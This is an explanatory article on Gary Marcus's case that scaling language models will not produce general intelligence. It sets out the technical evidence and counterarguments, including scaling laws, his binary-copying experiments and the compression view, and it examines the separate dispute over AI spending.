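# Gary Marcus's case against reaching general intelligence by scaling, and the dispute over what AI spending has bought

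## The scaling thesis, its terms and its critic

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist who has argued since 2022 that making language models larger will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Marcus opposes the scaling thesis, the view that these models will reach AGI if developers keep giving them more data and computing power. He also argues that companies and investors have spent far more on the attempt than its results justify. Supporters of scaling disagree with him on both points. Definitions of AGI vary, and the meaning of "scaling" has widened since the argument began.

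### How a language model is made

Developers start with a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and use software to split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, which uses billions or trillions of adjustable numbers to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage, a program feeds the network a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. One continuous computation of this kind is called a training run.

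After pretraining, a model continues text well but follows requests badly. It may answer a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Jared Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

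After that, people use the model. Each token it generates takes some computation, called inference compute, so a long answer costs more than a short one. So-called reasoning models write out pages of working before they answer, which often improves the answer and always raises the cost.

Researchers judge pretraining by its loss, the average error in predicting text that the model has not seen. For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. After "Happy birthday to", a decent model gives "you" a probability of perhaps 0.99, for an error of 0.01. After "For lunch I had", it may give "soup" only 0.05, so if the next word is "soup", the error is 3.0. The average over those two cases is about 1.5. Raising the number *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 4.5, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing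 among four or five equally likely words. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero, because text such as "For lunch I had" doesn't determine the next word.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measures its models on a fixed set of material from its own codebase. Its figures are therefore not directly comparable with those of a company that uses other text.

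Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. A billion people each doing one sum a second would need about three billion years to get through 10^26 operations. Training compute doesn't measure how capable the resulting model is, and improvements in method, known as algorithmic progress, can give the same capability for less compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a news report on Kaplan's article.

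A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A high score is some evidence of ability, but weaker evidence of how a system will perform in conditions the benchmark doesn't cover. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Benchmark scores are related to capability, but a large jump in score may reflect a small gain in ability, or the reverse.

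### From compute to general intelligence

The scaling thesis depends on three claims that people often state as one: more compute lowers loss predictably, lower loss brings more capability, and continued scaling will lead to AGI.

The best-known evidence that compute lowers loss is a 2020 paper from OpenAI, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Marcus (2025) traces much of the enthusiasm for scaling to this paper in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. The paper reported that loss follows a power law in model size, data and compute. Roughly, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. This predictability made the finding commercially important, because a developer could train a few small models and extrapolate from their losses to estimate the loss of a huge model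 before paying for it.

A forecast of loss covers only how well a model will predict text, and whether the model can debug a program or draft a contract is a separate question. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and he calls it an excellent research tool. But data from his own company, Anthropic, show that loss and capability can diverge once reinforcement learning is added. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an internal Anthropic index that combines many capability tests. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, but the reasoning model o3 scored higher, 149 to 137. The test set-ups differed, so the exact gaps deserve little weight.

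These cases are compatible with the idea that lower loss helps, but they show that capability can also rise without a change in loss. Evidence from 2026 fits that idea less easily. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Measures of capability did not speed up to match, and researchers have not agreed on why. Part of the difficulty may be the problem Lewis describes. Saying that capability rose "more slowly" than loss fell requires a scale on which each point of capability is worth the same, and nobody has one.

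The claim about AGI goes further than either of these, because it concerns what scaling will eventually achieve. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, put it about as strongly as anyone has: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" A person could accept every published loss curve, agree that better prediction brings better performance, and still think him wrong. Capability might level off short of the full human range. Some abilities might hardly depend on predicting text, which is close to what Marcus argued in his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Or the curves might hold, but the compute needed to reach AGI might cost more than anyone could pay. Someone could also expect AGI soon but think pretraining loss a poor guide to when it will arrive.

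### The pure and the extended thesis

In his 2025 article, Marcus argues against the pure scaling thesis, the idea that more data and more GPUs (the chips that supply the compute for training models) will lead to AGI with no basic change in architecture, the design of the network. By February of that year, he had concluded that the thesis had failed. His evidence included Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It had fifteen times the compute of its predecessor but still made elementary errors.

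By then many developers had moved to a broader position. The extended scaling thesis is that more compute spent on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference together will lead to AGI. Its supporters can accept that pretraining alone would have fallen short and still hold the thesis.

They can also point to faster gains in capability after the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The best score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years of the data as over the two years before, with the break in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. The match in timing is loose, since OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1, until that September,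 and there may be other causes. Still, if reinforcement learning and longer reasoning did produce the acceleration, it supports the extended thesis and gives little support to the pure one.

Marcus rejects both, on different grounds. In 2025 he acknowledged that inference compute was "a new thing to try to scale" and that more of it would help for a while on some kinds of problems. But he thought the method was unlikely to work well in the open-ended real world, because the gains developers were showing off were in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check answers and so generate large amounts of verified training data.

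The extended thesis is also harder to refute. A disappointing pretraining run was direct evidence against the pure version, but a defender of the extended version can reply that the developer should have used the compute for reinforcement learning instead. Neither version accounts separately for algorithmic progress, although a better method can improve a model without more compute.

### Gary Marcus

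Marcus came to AI from the study of how children learn language. He was born in Baltimore in 1970 and took his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under the psychologist Steven Pinker, with a thesis on rules and exceptions in word endings. English-speaking children often start saying "goed" after they have been correctly saying "went". Marcus and Pinker argued that children memorize irregular forms and apply a rule, adding *-ed*, whenever memory fails them. Rival researchers held that one neural network could learn both regular and irregular verbs without an explicit rule. Marcus has written about whether networks can do without rules ever since, from a 1992 monograph on language acquisition to *Taming Silicon Valley*, a recent book on the technical and moral failings of the AI industry, which he discussed with Leah Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*. His other books include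 *The Algebraic Mind*, *Kluge* and the best-seller *Guitar Zero*. He is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded the machine-learning firm Geometric Intelligence in 2014, sold it to Uber in 2016 and helped to launch Uber AI Labs, according to two short biographies, MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus* and Worth's *Gary Marcus*. He has testified before the US Senate and now makes most of his case in a newsletter, *Marcus on AI*.

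### Four kinds of spending

Marcus has made the financial argument in his newsletter since August 2023, when he asked whether generative AI might turn out to be a dud. This part of the dispute involves four kinds of sums, and people often quote one as if it were another.

The narrowest measure is the cost of a single training run, meaning the chips and electricity for the one computation that produces a model. The cost of all research compute is much larger and includes small trial runs, failed runs, reinforcement learning experiments and testing. The two are easily confused. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) calls training "ridiculously expensive" and supports this with a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop. That figure covers the development of several models. A reader who took it as the price of one run would badly overestimate what a run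 costs, and might assume that money spent on finding better methods had gone into making the model bigger.

The cost of serving users grows as they use the product more, and revenue normally grows with it, whereas a company pays for research before it knows whether anyone will buy the result. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) estimates that of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Downing adds that Claude brings in enough revenue to cover the cost of serving it. A company in that position can make money on its customers and still lose money overall. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI calculates that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in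 the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. These totals don't show how much of the growth came from research and how much from serving customers.

Data-centre construction is the largest of the four, and other companies pay for most of it. Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, and a company charges it against profits over the years it uses them. The total includes assets that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

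Adding the cost of building data centres to the AI companies' compute bills counts some of the same money twice. Suppose a cloud company builds a data centre for $10 billion and an AI company rents it for $2.5 billion a year. The builder recovers its $10 billion through the rent, so whether the building was a good investment depends on whether the tenant can keep paying.

### Two separate disputes

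The spending on AI could turn out to be justified or unjustified whether or not scaling reaches AGI. Reaching AGI depends on what machines will be able to do, while the case for the spending depends on revenue, costs and dates.

If scaling works and five companies reach AGI within a few months of one another by much the same methods, competition could push prices down towards the cost of running the machines. Customers would then get most of the benefit, and the investors who paid for the research might never recover their money. Marcus has been predicting a milder version of this since 2023. His argument, which applies equally if the products are excellent, was that companies with similar techniques and data would have no lasting advantage over each other and would end up in price wars.

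Software can make a great deal of money without being intelligent, as spreadsheets did. Even if scaling stalls well short of AGI, models that can only write software and handle routine office work might still bring in enough revenue to repay the data centres, provided that customers value the work and the chips last long enough.

The two disputes are connected by what investors expect. Marcus wrote in 2025 that most of the money was invested on the premise that one of these companies would reach AGI. If he is right, growing doubt about AGI could lower share prices and cut off loans even while the products sold as well as before. But his financial case does not depend on that premise. By November 2026 he was acknowledging an argument that the models were improving, and answering that they might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested in them.

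## Marcus's argument that scaling will not produce general intelligence

Marcus's argument began in 1997, before large language models existed, with a result from networks of about thirty units. In 2025 he was still using that result to explain GPT-5's faults.

### Copying binary numbers

In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus gives a small version of the experiment. A learner sees four strings of digits, each with its correct output:

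- 1010 → 1010
- 0100 → 0100
- 1110 → 1110
- 0000 → 0000

The learner then has to supply the output for 1111. Nearly everyone answers 1111. But all four examples end in 0, so they fit equally well with a rule that copies the first three digits and then writes 0, which gives 1110. Marcus trained a network on strings ending in 0, which are the even numbers in binary notation, and for 1111 (15) it generally produced 1110 (14).

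Marcus had already reported the experiment with ten digits in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). His network had ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units. It copied every string when he trained it on all 1,024 possible strings, but when he trained it only on the even numbers, it failed on the odd ones. Given ten 1s, it produced nine 1s and a 0. It still failed when he varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of layers and the order of the examples.

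The cause lies in backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units. After each example, the weight from a unit *a* to an output unit *j* changes by this amount:

learning rate × (target of *j* − output of *j*) × output of *j* × (1 − output of *j*) × activation of *a*

In the even-number training, the last input unit always had an activation of 0, so the product was always zero and the connections from that unit kept their random starting values. The last output unit always had a target of 0, so training pushed it towards 0 whatever the other digits were. Learning to copy the first nine digits could not correct this, because the formula for one output contains no term for any other output. Marcus calls this property training independence and does not regard it as a malfunction. No training example ended in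 1, so predicting a final 0 was a reasonable inference from the data, though not one that people make.

He concluded that such networks interpolate. An input lies inside what he calls the training space if each of its features appeared in training. The string 0110 is inside, even though it isn't among the four examples, because each of its digits had appeared in that position. The string 1111 is outside because at least one of its digits had not. Marcus's networks could often fill gaps inside the space, but they could not carry a pattern beyond it. A person who has grasped the rule "output = input" can apply it to any value, familiar or not, whereas the network had in effect learned a separate problem for each digit.

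The result bears on scaling mainly because more examples of the same kind would not have helped. Marcus trained a different type of network, one that predicts the next word, on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". It could not complete "a blicket is a ...". By his reasoning, a network trained on 999 words in this way would still fail on the thousandth. In another test, he trained a network to invert all sixteen four-digit binary strings, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1, and then to copy only the strings ending in 0. It still could not copy 1111, although it had learned to invert it, so having used the relevant unit before was not enough.

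Babies seem able to recognize a pattern in words they haven't heard before. Marcus and three colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-word "sentences" with either an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga", or an ABB pattern. They then played sentences made entirely of new words. The babies looked longer towards the loudspeaker when the pattern differed from the one they had heard, so they had evidently learned something more abstract than the words. The experiment doesn't show what mechanism they used.

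Marcus argued that when a network spreads a variable over many units, backpropagation does not find a rule such as "copy the input" from a limited set of examples. He accepts that a neural network can implement this rule. For example, a network with one input unit joined to one output unit by a weight of exactly 1.0 will copy any number.

### What later networks could do

Some later networks can solve the copying task. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, trained two networks on the sixteen even numbers from 0 to 30 and tested them on the odd numbers up to 31. In the first, every connection had its own weight, as in Marcus's experiment, and over 100 runs it copied an average of 12% of the odd numbers correctly. The second was convolutional, like many image-recognition networks. It applied the same small set of weights at every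 position, so whatever it learned about copying a digit in the first four places also applied to the fifth, and it copied 100% of the odd numbers correctly.

Marcus had already answered this reply in 2018, when he wrote that convolution solves one class of problem, in which a thing keeps its identity when it moves, and is not a general solution. Mitchell and Bowers accepted that success on one task might be only a convenient trick. They went on to test convolution on the ABA and ABB patterns, using new words rather than new positions, and it worked there too. Their results show that a network without explicit symbols can generalise outside its training space. But in both tasks the designers had first identified the problem's symmetry and then built it into the network, which is close to what Marcus recommends.

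Today's language models share weights as well. A transformer, the type of network behind them, applies the same weights at every position in a text, and its software splits an unfamiliar word like "blicket" into familiar pieces. Marcus's 1998 derivation covers networks that adjust each weight independently, so it does not directly apply to transformers. Researchers need experiments to determine whether transformers fail in a similar way.

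Experiments have produced mixed results. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) found that networks could learn equality and apply it to items they had not been trained on. The networks also learned ABA sequences from positive examples alone, and solved a harder, hierarchical equality problem after training only on simple equality.

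Other researchers have tested compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found in 2017 that the language networks of the time did well when the test differed little from the training but failed badly when it required them to recombine familiar parts systematically. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) describes later results as mixed, with no conclusive demonstration that neural networks reliably generalise this way.

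*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), a study of images, reports that accuracy fell by between 27% and 95% on combinations of concepts missing from the training set. Adding more data of the same kind was not enough to fix this, but adding more concepts helped, even with the total number of images held fixed. The finding supports Marcus on the narrow point that models don't learn a rule from repetition. It is less damaging to scaling as companies practise it, because a larger collection of internet text usually contains more kinds of things as well as more examples of each.

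### "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal"

Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, overtook other methods in image and speech recognition after 2012. Marcus argued that these networks had the same weakness as earlier ones. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) opens by asking whether deep learning is approaching a wall, and lists ten problems with it.

The first is deep learning's need for data. Marcus defines a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who reads that definition can say whether they have a schmister, without seeing thousands of examples. Deep learning systems at the time could not learn from a definition. Language models can now use a new word correctly when the prompt defines it, so they no longer have this particular limitation.

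Marcus also cited systems that failed after small changes that people would hardly notice. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen models that answered questions about passages of text. Adding one irrelevant sentence to each passage cut the models' average accuracy from 75% to 36%. When researchers at the company Vicarious slightly changed the height of the paddle in the video game Breakout, a system that had learned the game failed. According to a widely circulated video, a similar system had discovered that it could tunnel through the wall of bricks. Marcus replied that it had no concept of a wall, only responses suited to the exact scenes it had practised on.

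Most of this is what researchers call distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. Marcus traced several of the ten problems to his copying experiment and wrote that deep learning still had no general solution to generalising outside the training space. For that reason, "more than any other", he thought the field would need other methods to reach AGI. The link between the old result and the new ones was looser than this suggests, because in 1998 he could derive the failure from the equations, while in 2018 he was pointing to a resemblance between that failure and other people's findings about much more complicated networks.

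Marcus also conceded in the paper that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any other technique. He objected that data are never infinite.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Two years later OpenAI published its scaling laws and then GPT-3, and some people in the field began to think that scaling would fix these faults. Marcus responded in March 2022 with an essay in the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which makes three points against the scaling laws.

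Marcus wrote that the measures that improved with scale were of how well a model predicts words, and that predicting words is not the same as comprehension. Most supporters of scaling would accept that distinction, but they expect better prediction to lead to comprehension. Marcus offered no measure of "genuine comprehension" that could settle the question.

He also wrote that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature like gravity. He compared them to Moore's law, the trend towards ever denser computer chips, which held for decades and then arguably slowed.

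Finally, he wrote that scaling had already begun to falter on some measures. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere who studied models larger than GPT-3 had found that extra size did less to improve toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He summarized a 2022 Google paper as concluding that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. New evidence could weaken this point more easily than the other two, and in 2024 he conceded that scaling had "undeniably helped" but maintained that it had not solved any of the problems.

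The essay's best-known example came from tests that Marcus ran with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. They gave GPT-3 a story to continue, in which you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, but you have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty. The story stops just before saying what you do next, and GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus took this as proof that the model could not reason about everyday things. Another possible reading is that the continuation suits the genre. A story that dwells on a drink the hero can't smell sounds like a story about poison, and GPT-3 was built to continue text, not to give advice.

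He drew a broader lesson from the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a contest based on a dungeon game from 1987. A system built purely on hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of about three to one. Marcus suspected this was because the game generates a new dungeon every time, so a player can't rely on remembered sequences of moves and has to reason about what the objects do. The result is good evidence that rules worked better than learning for that game in that year. It is weaker evidence about scaling language models, because the deep-learning entries were game-playing agents.

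Marcus's own tests give some idea of how later models handle such cases. When he tried GPT-5 for about an hour in August 2025, it answered several of his first questions correctly, and OpenAI had already corrected an early error in counting letters. It did badly only when he turned to images. Chess had become his favourite example among games, and Mathieu Acher, whom he relies on for chess tests, found that GPT-5 still had trouble following the rules. Simple errors in text had thus become harder to find, but the model still made mistakes in keeping track of a board or a picture. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and developers have since released much stronger models.

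### Restatements from 2024 to 2025

Marcus reviewed his essay on its second anniversary in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress", including GPT-4, but judged most of the essay's statements "still true". Apart from adding newer examples, the only change he wanted was to soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all of them.

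By November 2024 Marcus was making the stronger claim, in *CONFIRMED*, that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns, as he had been saying since April. His new evidence was a podcast remark by the investor Marc Andreessen that companies were adding chips at the same rate without getting the same gains in intelligence, and a report by the editor Amir Efrati that improvements were slowing in OpenAI's forthcoming Orion model. These two remarks were thin support for such a general claim. Epoch AI's index of capabilities also dates the start of faster progress to April 2024, the month Marcus first announced diminishing returns. He can reply that the acceleration came from reasoning models, which went beyond the pure scaling he was criticising.

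He made roughly that reply in early 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. He acknowledged that there had been one more huge advance since his essay, and that having models reason for longer when answering was working "to some degree". But the essay had indeed already said that the field would need new techniques, and he counted this as one. By that standard, though, both the failure of scaling and the success of almost anything developers add to it count in his favour, and only a large gain from pretraining alone could count against him.

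OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spent months building very high expectations. Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, called the model an incremental advance, barely better than a rival released a month earlier. He wrote that dozens of attempts to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 had fallen short because of the weakness he had found in 1998, and he cited a new Arizona State University study of reasoning models in support. He described the belief that scaling alone would reach AGI as a hypothesis that had received half a trillion dollars and more benefit of the doubt than any other. But GPT-5 was weak evidence for his explanation, because one disappointing release can have many causes, including how much the developer chose to spend on running the model.

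In December 2025, after NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, Marcus declared the matter settled in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*. His main evidence was that prominent researchers now agreed with him, including Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who had raised serious concerns about the current approach in his keynote. Expert opinion had changed, but that is not a measure of what the models could do. People can also doubt that scaling is enough without accepting Marcus's account of what is missing.

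### What Marcus would build instead

Marcus wants hybrid systems, also called neurosymbolic AI, which join neural networks to explicit symbols and rules. A symbol is a code that stands for something, and a rule is an operation that works on whatever the symbol stands for, as *x* = *y* + 2 works for any *y*. He has never proposed abandoning neural networks. In 2018 he compared deep learning to a power screwdriver, a good tool that builders need to use alongside others.

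Marcus uses the spell-checker to show why both neural and symbolic methods are useful. A neural or statistical method can learn from millions of users that people who type "teh" usually mean "the", without anyone writing a rule. But Google also corrects "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", a mistake that probably no user had made before. Marcus lists other advantages of symbols in the Nautilus essay. Much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form, and relearning it all from raw data seems wasteful. Symbolic programs do arithmetic reliably, engineers can verify them formally, and people can inspect their workings.

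*The Algebraic Mind* was more specific about what such a system needs. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) reduces the book's requirements to three. The system must perform operations over variables, so that it can apply a rule for adding *-ed* to a verb it has never encountered. It must represent structure, so that it can distinguish "the book that is on the table" from "the table that is on the book". And it must distinguish individuals from kinds, so that it represents Felix as a particular cat and not just as a set of catlike features.

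The third requirement leads to what Marcus now calls world models, lasting records of what exists and what state it is in. A chess program keeps such a record by storing the position of every piece and updating it after each move. A language model receives the moves as text and has to work out the position from them. Marcus also blames the lack of explicit stored facts for hallucinations, which are models' fluent but false statements.

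Marcus would also build in some knowledge from the start. Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke have argued that infants are born with basic notions of objects, space and time. Marcus suggests that designers treat these notions as hypotheses about what a machine should have before it starts to learn.

Marcus acknowledges that the older symbolic systems were often brittle and did badly at recognising images and speech. In 2018 he admitted that no hybrid had yet scaled to anything like general intelligence. He has since pointed to DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as hybrids that succeeded, though each was built for a single domain. The hardest item on his list from 2001 was a way for the machine to extract rules from examples by itself. Without it, people have to write the rules, which is what limited symbolic AI. Chuma and colleagues propose a scheme for attaching a value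 to a variable and recovering it exactly, which addresses a different item on the list.

### The argument as a series of premises

Put in order, Marcus's reasoning runs as follows.

1. A general intelligence has to deal reliably with situations unlike those in its training.
2. To do that, it needs abstract rules that apply to any instance, and lasting representations of particular things and facts.
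3. Neural networks that learn only by fitting examples do not reliably acquire either.
4. More data and compute widen the range of situations that resemble the training examples, but the failures outside that range remain.
5. Larger models of the same kind will therefore not reach AGI, and developers will have to add something else.

Few people on either side dispute the first premise. The second is less demanding than it looks, because Marcus accepts that a network which copies every possible input has implemented the rule for copying. A network that learned such rules without help would satisfy the second premise and refute the third. Results like those of Geiger and colleagues show that networks can sometimes learn an abstract relation from examples, so Marcus has to argue that they don't do so reliably.

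The argument against scaling depends most on the fourth premise. Even if failures outside the training range never disappear, the range could grow until it includes nearly everything people want done. A system with that range might do almost all intellectual work and still fail Marcus's tests. His concession about infinite data allows for something like this. He answers that the world produces unusual cases without end, and that some of them matter a great deal. In the 2022 essay he describes a Tesla in self-driving mode that met a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. The car recognised neither the person nor the sign, and the driver had to take over. How much this weighs against scaling depends on how often such cases arise and how serious the resulting failures are, which will differ between driving a car and drafting a letter.

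### Three separate claims

Marcus often combines three claims that need different evidence. The logical claim is that scaling laws describe what has happened so far and could stop holding. The empirical claim is that returns to scaling are already falling. The architectural claim is that language models alone cannot reach AGI at any size.

The logical claim is true, and no further good results could refute it, but for the same reason it proves little. It gives no reason to expect the trend to break this year rather than in twenty years, and it applies equally to an observed slowdown, which may also end.

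If returns to scaling held steady for another decade, Marcus's empirical claim would be false, but his logical claim that nothing guaranteed those returns could still be true. Testing the empirical claim also requires specifying how returns are measured, because loss, benchmark scores and revenue can move differently, and Marcus switches between them in his posts.

Falling returns from scaling would not show that general intelligence requires a different architecture, as Marcus claims. Each doubling of compute might bring a smaller gain than the last, but three more doublings might still be enough. Returns might also fall because developers had run short of good text, and new sources of data could then restore them without any change in architecture.

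Marcus's claim about architecture could also be true while returns are rising. He ended his 2024 report card by saying that the field was mostly "chasing ladders to the moon", and a ladder can grow faster every year and still be the wrong way to get there. If the comparison holds, rapid benchmark gains since 2024 are strong evidence against his announcement of diminishing returns but hardly any evidence against his view of architecture.

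The clearest evidence against the architectural claim would be a language model that handled unfamiliar cases as reliably as people do, with no symbolic help. But Marcus uses the term "neurosymbolic" broadly. In early 2025 he applied it to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because its developers had used hand-written rules to check some of its answers during training. The finished model is a neural network that contains none of these rules. If using rules in training makes a system neurosymbolic, then few of the leading models are language models alone, and their successes cannot show whether language models alone would have been enough.

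## The case for scaling

Supporters of scaling still rely on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, whose doubts about current methods Marcus welcomed in 2025. Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods which can use more computation beat methods built on human expertise by a wide margin, largely because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation they have were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a program. Adding it often does help over a single project, but over a slightly longer period computers become so much more powerful that methods able to use the extra power pull ahead.

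His examples included chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching through huge numbers of possible moves. Sutton recalls that this dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to give their programs a human understanding of the game.

Sutton also concluded that designers should stop trying to build in the contents of minds, which he considered endlessly complex. He named space, objects and symmetries as things to leave out, whereas Marcus wants to build in basic notions of objects and space. Sutton argued that designers should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover such structure for itself.

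The general methods Sutton had in mind in his essay were search and learning, and he made no forecast about language models. One can accept his lesson and still doubt that learning from a finite stock of human writing is the right kind of learning, so his criticisms in 2025 are consistent with the essay.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, applied the idea to language models after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and had much the same design. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen admits that he had expected the gains from size to tail off at around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), but GPT-3 had 175 billion and the trend held. GPT-3 could also learn a new task, such as unscrambling words, from a few examples in the prompt, though nobody had designed it to do so.

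Branwen took this as support for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks on ever more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything in the data. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, compute matters a great deal but researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind.

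Supporters of scaling now argue that more compute predictably lowers a model's loss, and that to predict text well, a model has to represent what the text is about. They also argue that reinforcement learning turns that knowledge into useful behaviour, that extra computation when the model answers improves the results further, and that better models help people build the next ones. The scaling laws of 2020 are evidence for the claim about loss, but the other claims need separate support.

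### Prediction as compression

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most modern AI techniques, though they may look separate, harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He treats "compressor" and "predictor" as equivalent.

Suppose two people want to send each other text in as few bits (ones and zeros) as possible. If their code treated 50,000 possible tokens as equally likely, each token would take about 15.6 bits. But if both have a copy of the same language model, they can use short codes for tokens the model considers likely and long codes for the rest. Under the formula in *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026), a token takes −log₂(*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to it. For example, "you" takes about 0.015 bits after "Happy birthday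 to", where its probability is 0.99, and "soup" takes 4.3 bits after "For lunch I had", where its probability is 0.05. A token can take less than one bit because the code covers a long stretch of text at once. The receiver runs the same model on the text decoded so far, gets the same probabilities and uses them to reverse the code.

The pretraining loss, measured in bits, is the average number of bits needed to encode each token. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text, if the receiver already has the model. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves a more exact version. Any next-token predictor can be converted into a compressor that keeps its inputs in order, and any such compressor can be converted into a predictor, with almost no difference in error.

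The mathematics doesn't show that a good compressor is intelligent, but there is some empirical evidence for it. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how well language models compress text with how well they do on benchmarks. Pass describes the correlation it found on tests of knowledge and reasoning as high. But a correlation among existing models could have a common cause, such as better data improving both compression and benchmark scores.

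Branwen argues that the easy ways of predicting text run out. A program with no information about English needs 8 bits for each character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, a model's sentences begin to make sense. Branwen estimates that people who guess a text letter by letter can get down to about 0.7, because they know what the text is about. To close the remaining gap, a model would have to stop predicting that ice cream "melts" in a freezer, or that a character who has just died answers the door.

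These mistakes hardly affect the average loss. A model that chooses at random between "he" and "she" for a woman named Janelle does less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets it right, though any reader would notice the error. Branwen concludes that the last small reductions in loss require the most intelligence.

Branwen also explains why a network might learn a rule instead of memorizing examples, the question raised by Marcus's copying experiment. He agrees that networks take shortcuts, since storing a few thousand sums takes less capacity than representing addition. But no network can store every sum on the internet, so with enough varied examples, learning a general method of adding takes less capacity than memorizing the answers. Marcus's network could learn to end every answer in 0 because none of its examples contradicted that, whereas a large enough collection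 of text would usually include a counterexample. Marcus can still reply that some situations are too unusual for the text to cover.

Branwen was less sure of the theory than his conclusions suggest. He wrote that the theory had always felt to him like a magic trick, since many methods that are universal in principle are useless in practice. A model might need more text than exists, or it might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. The theory alone had not convinced him, but GPT-3's performance did.

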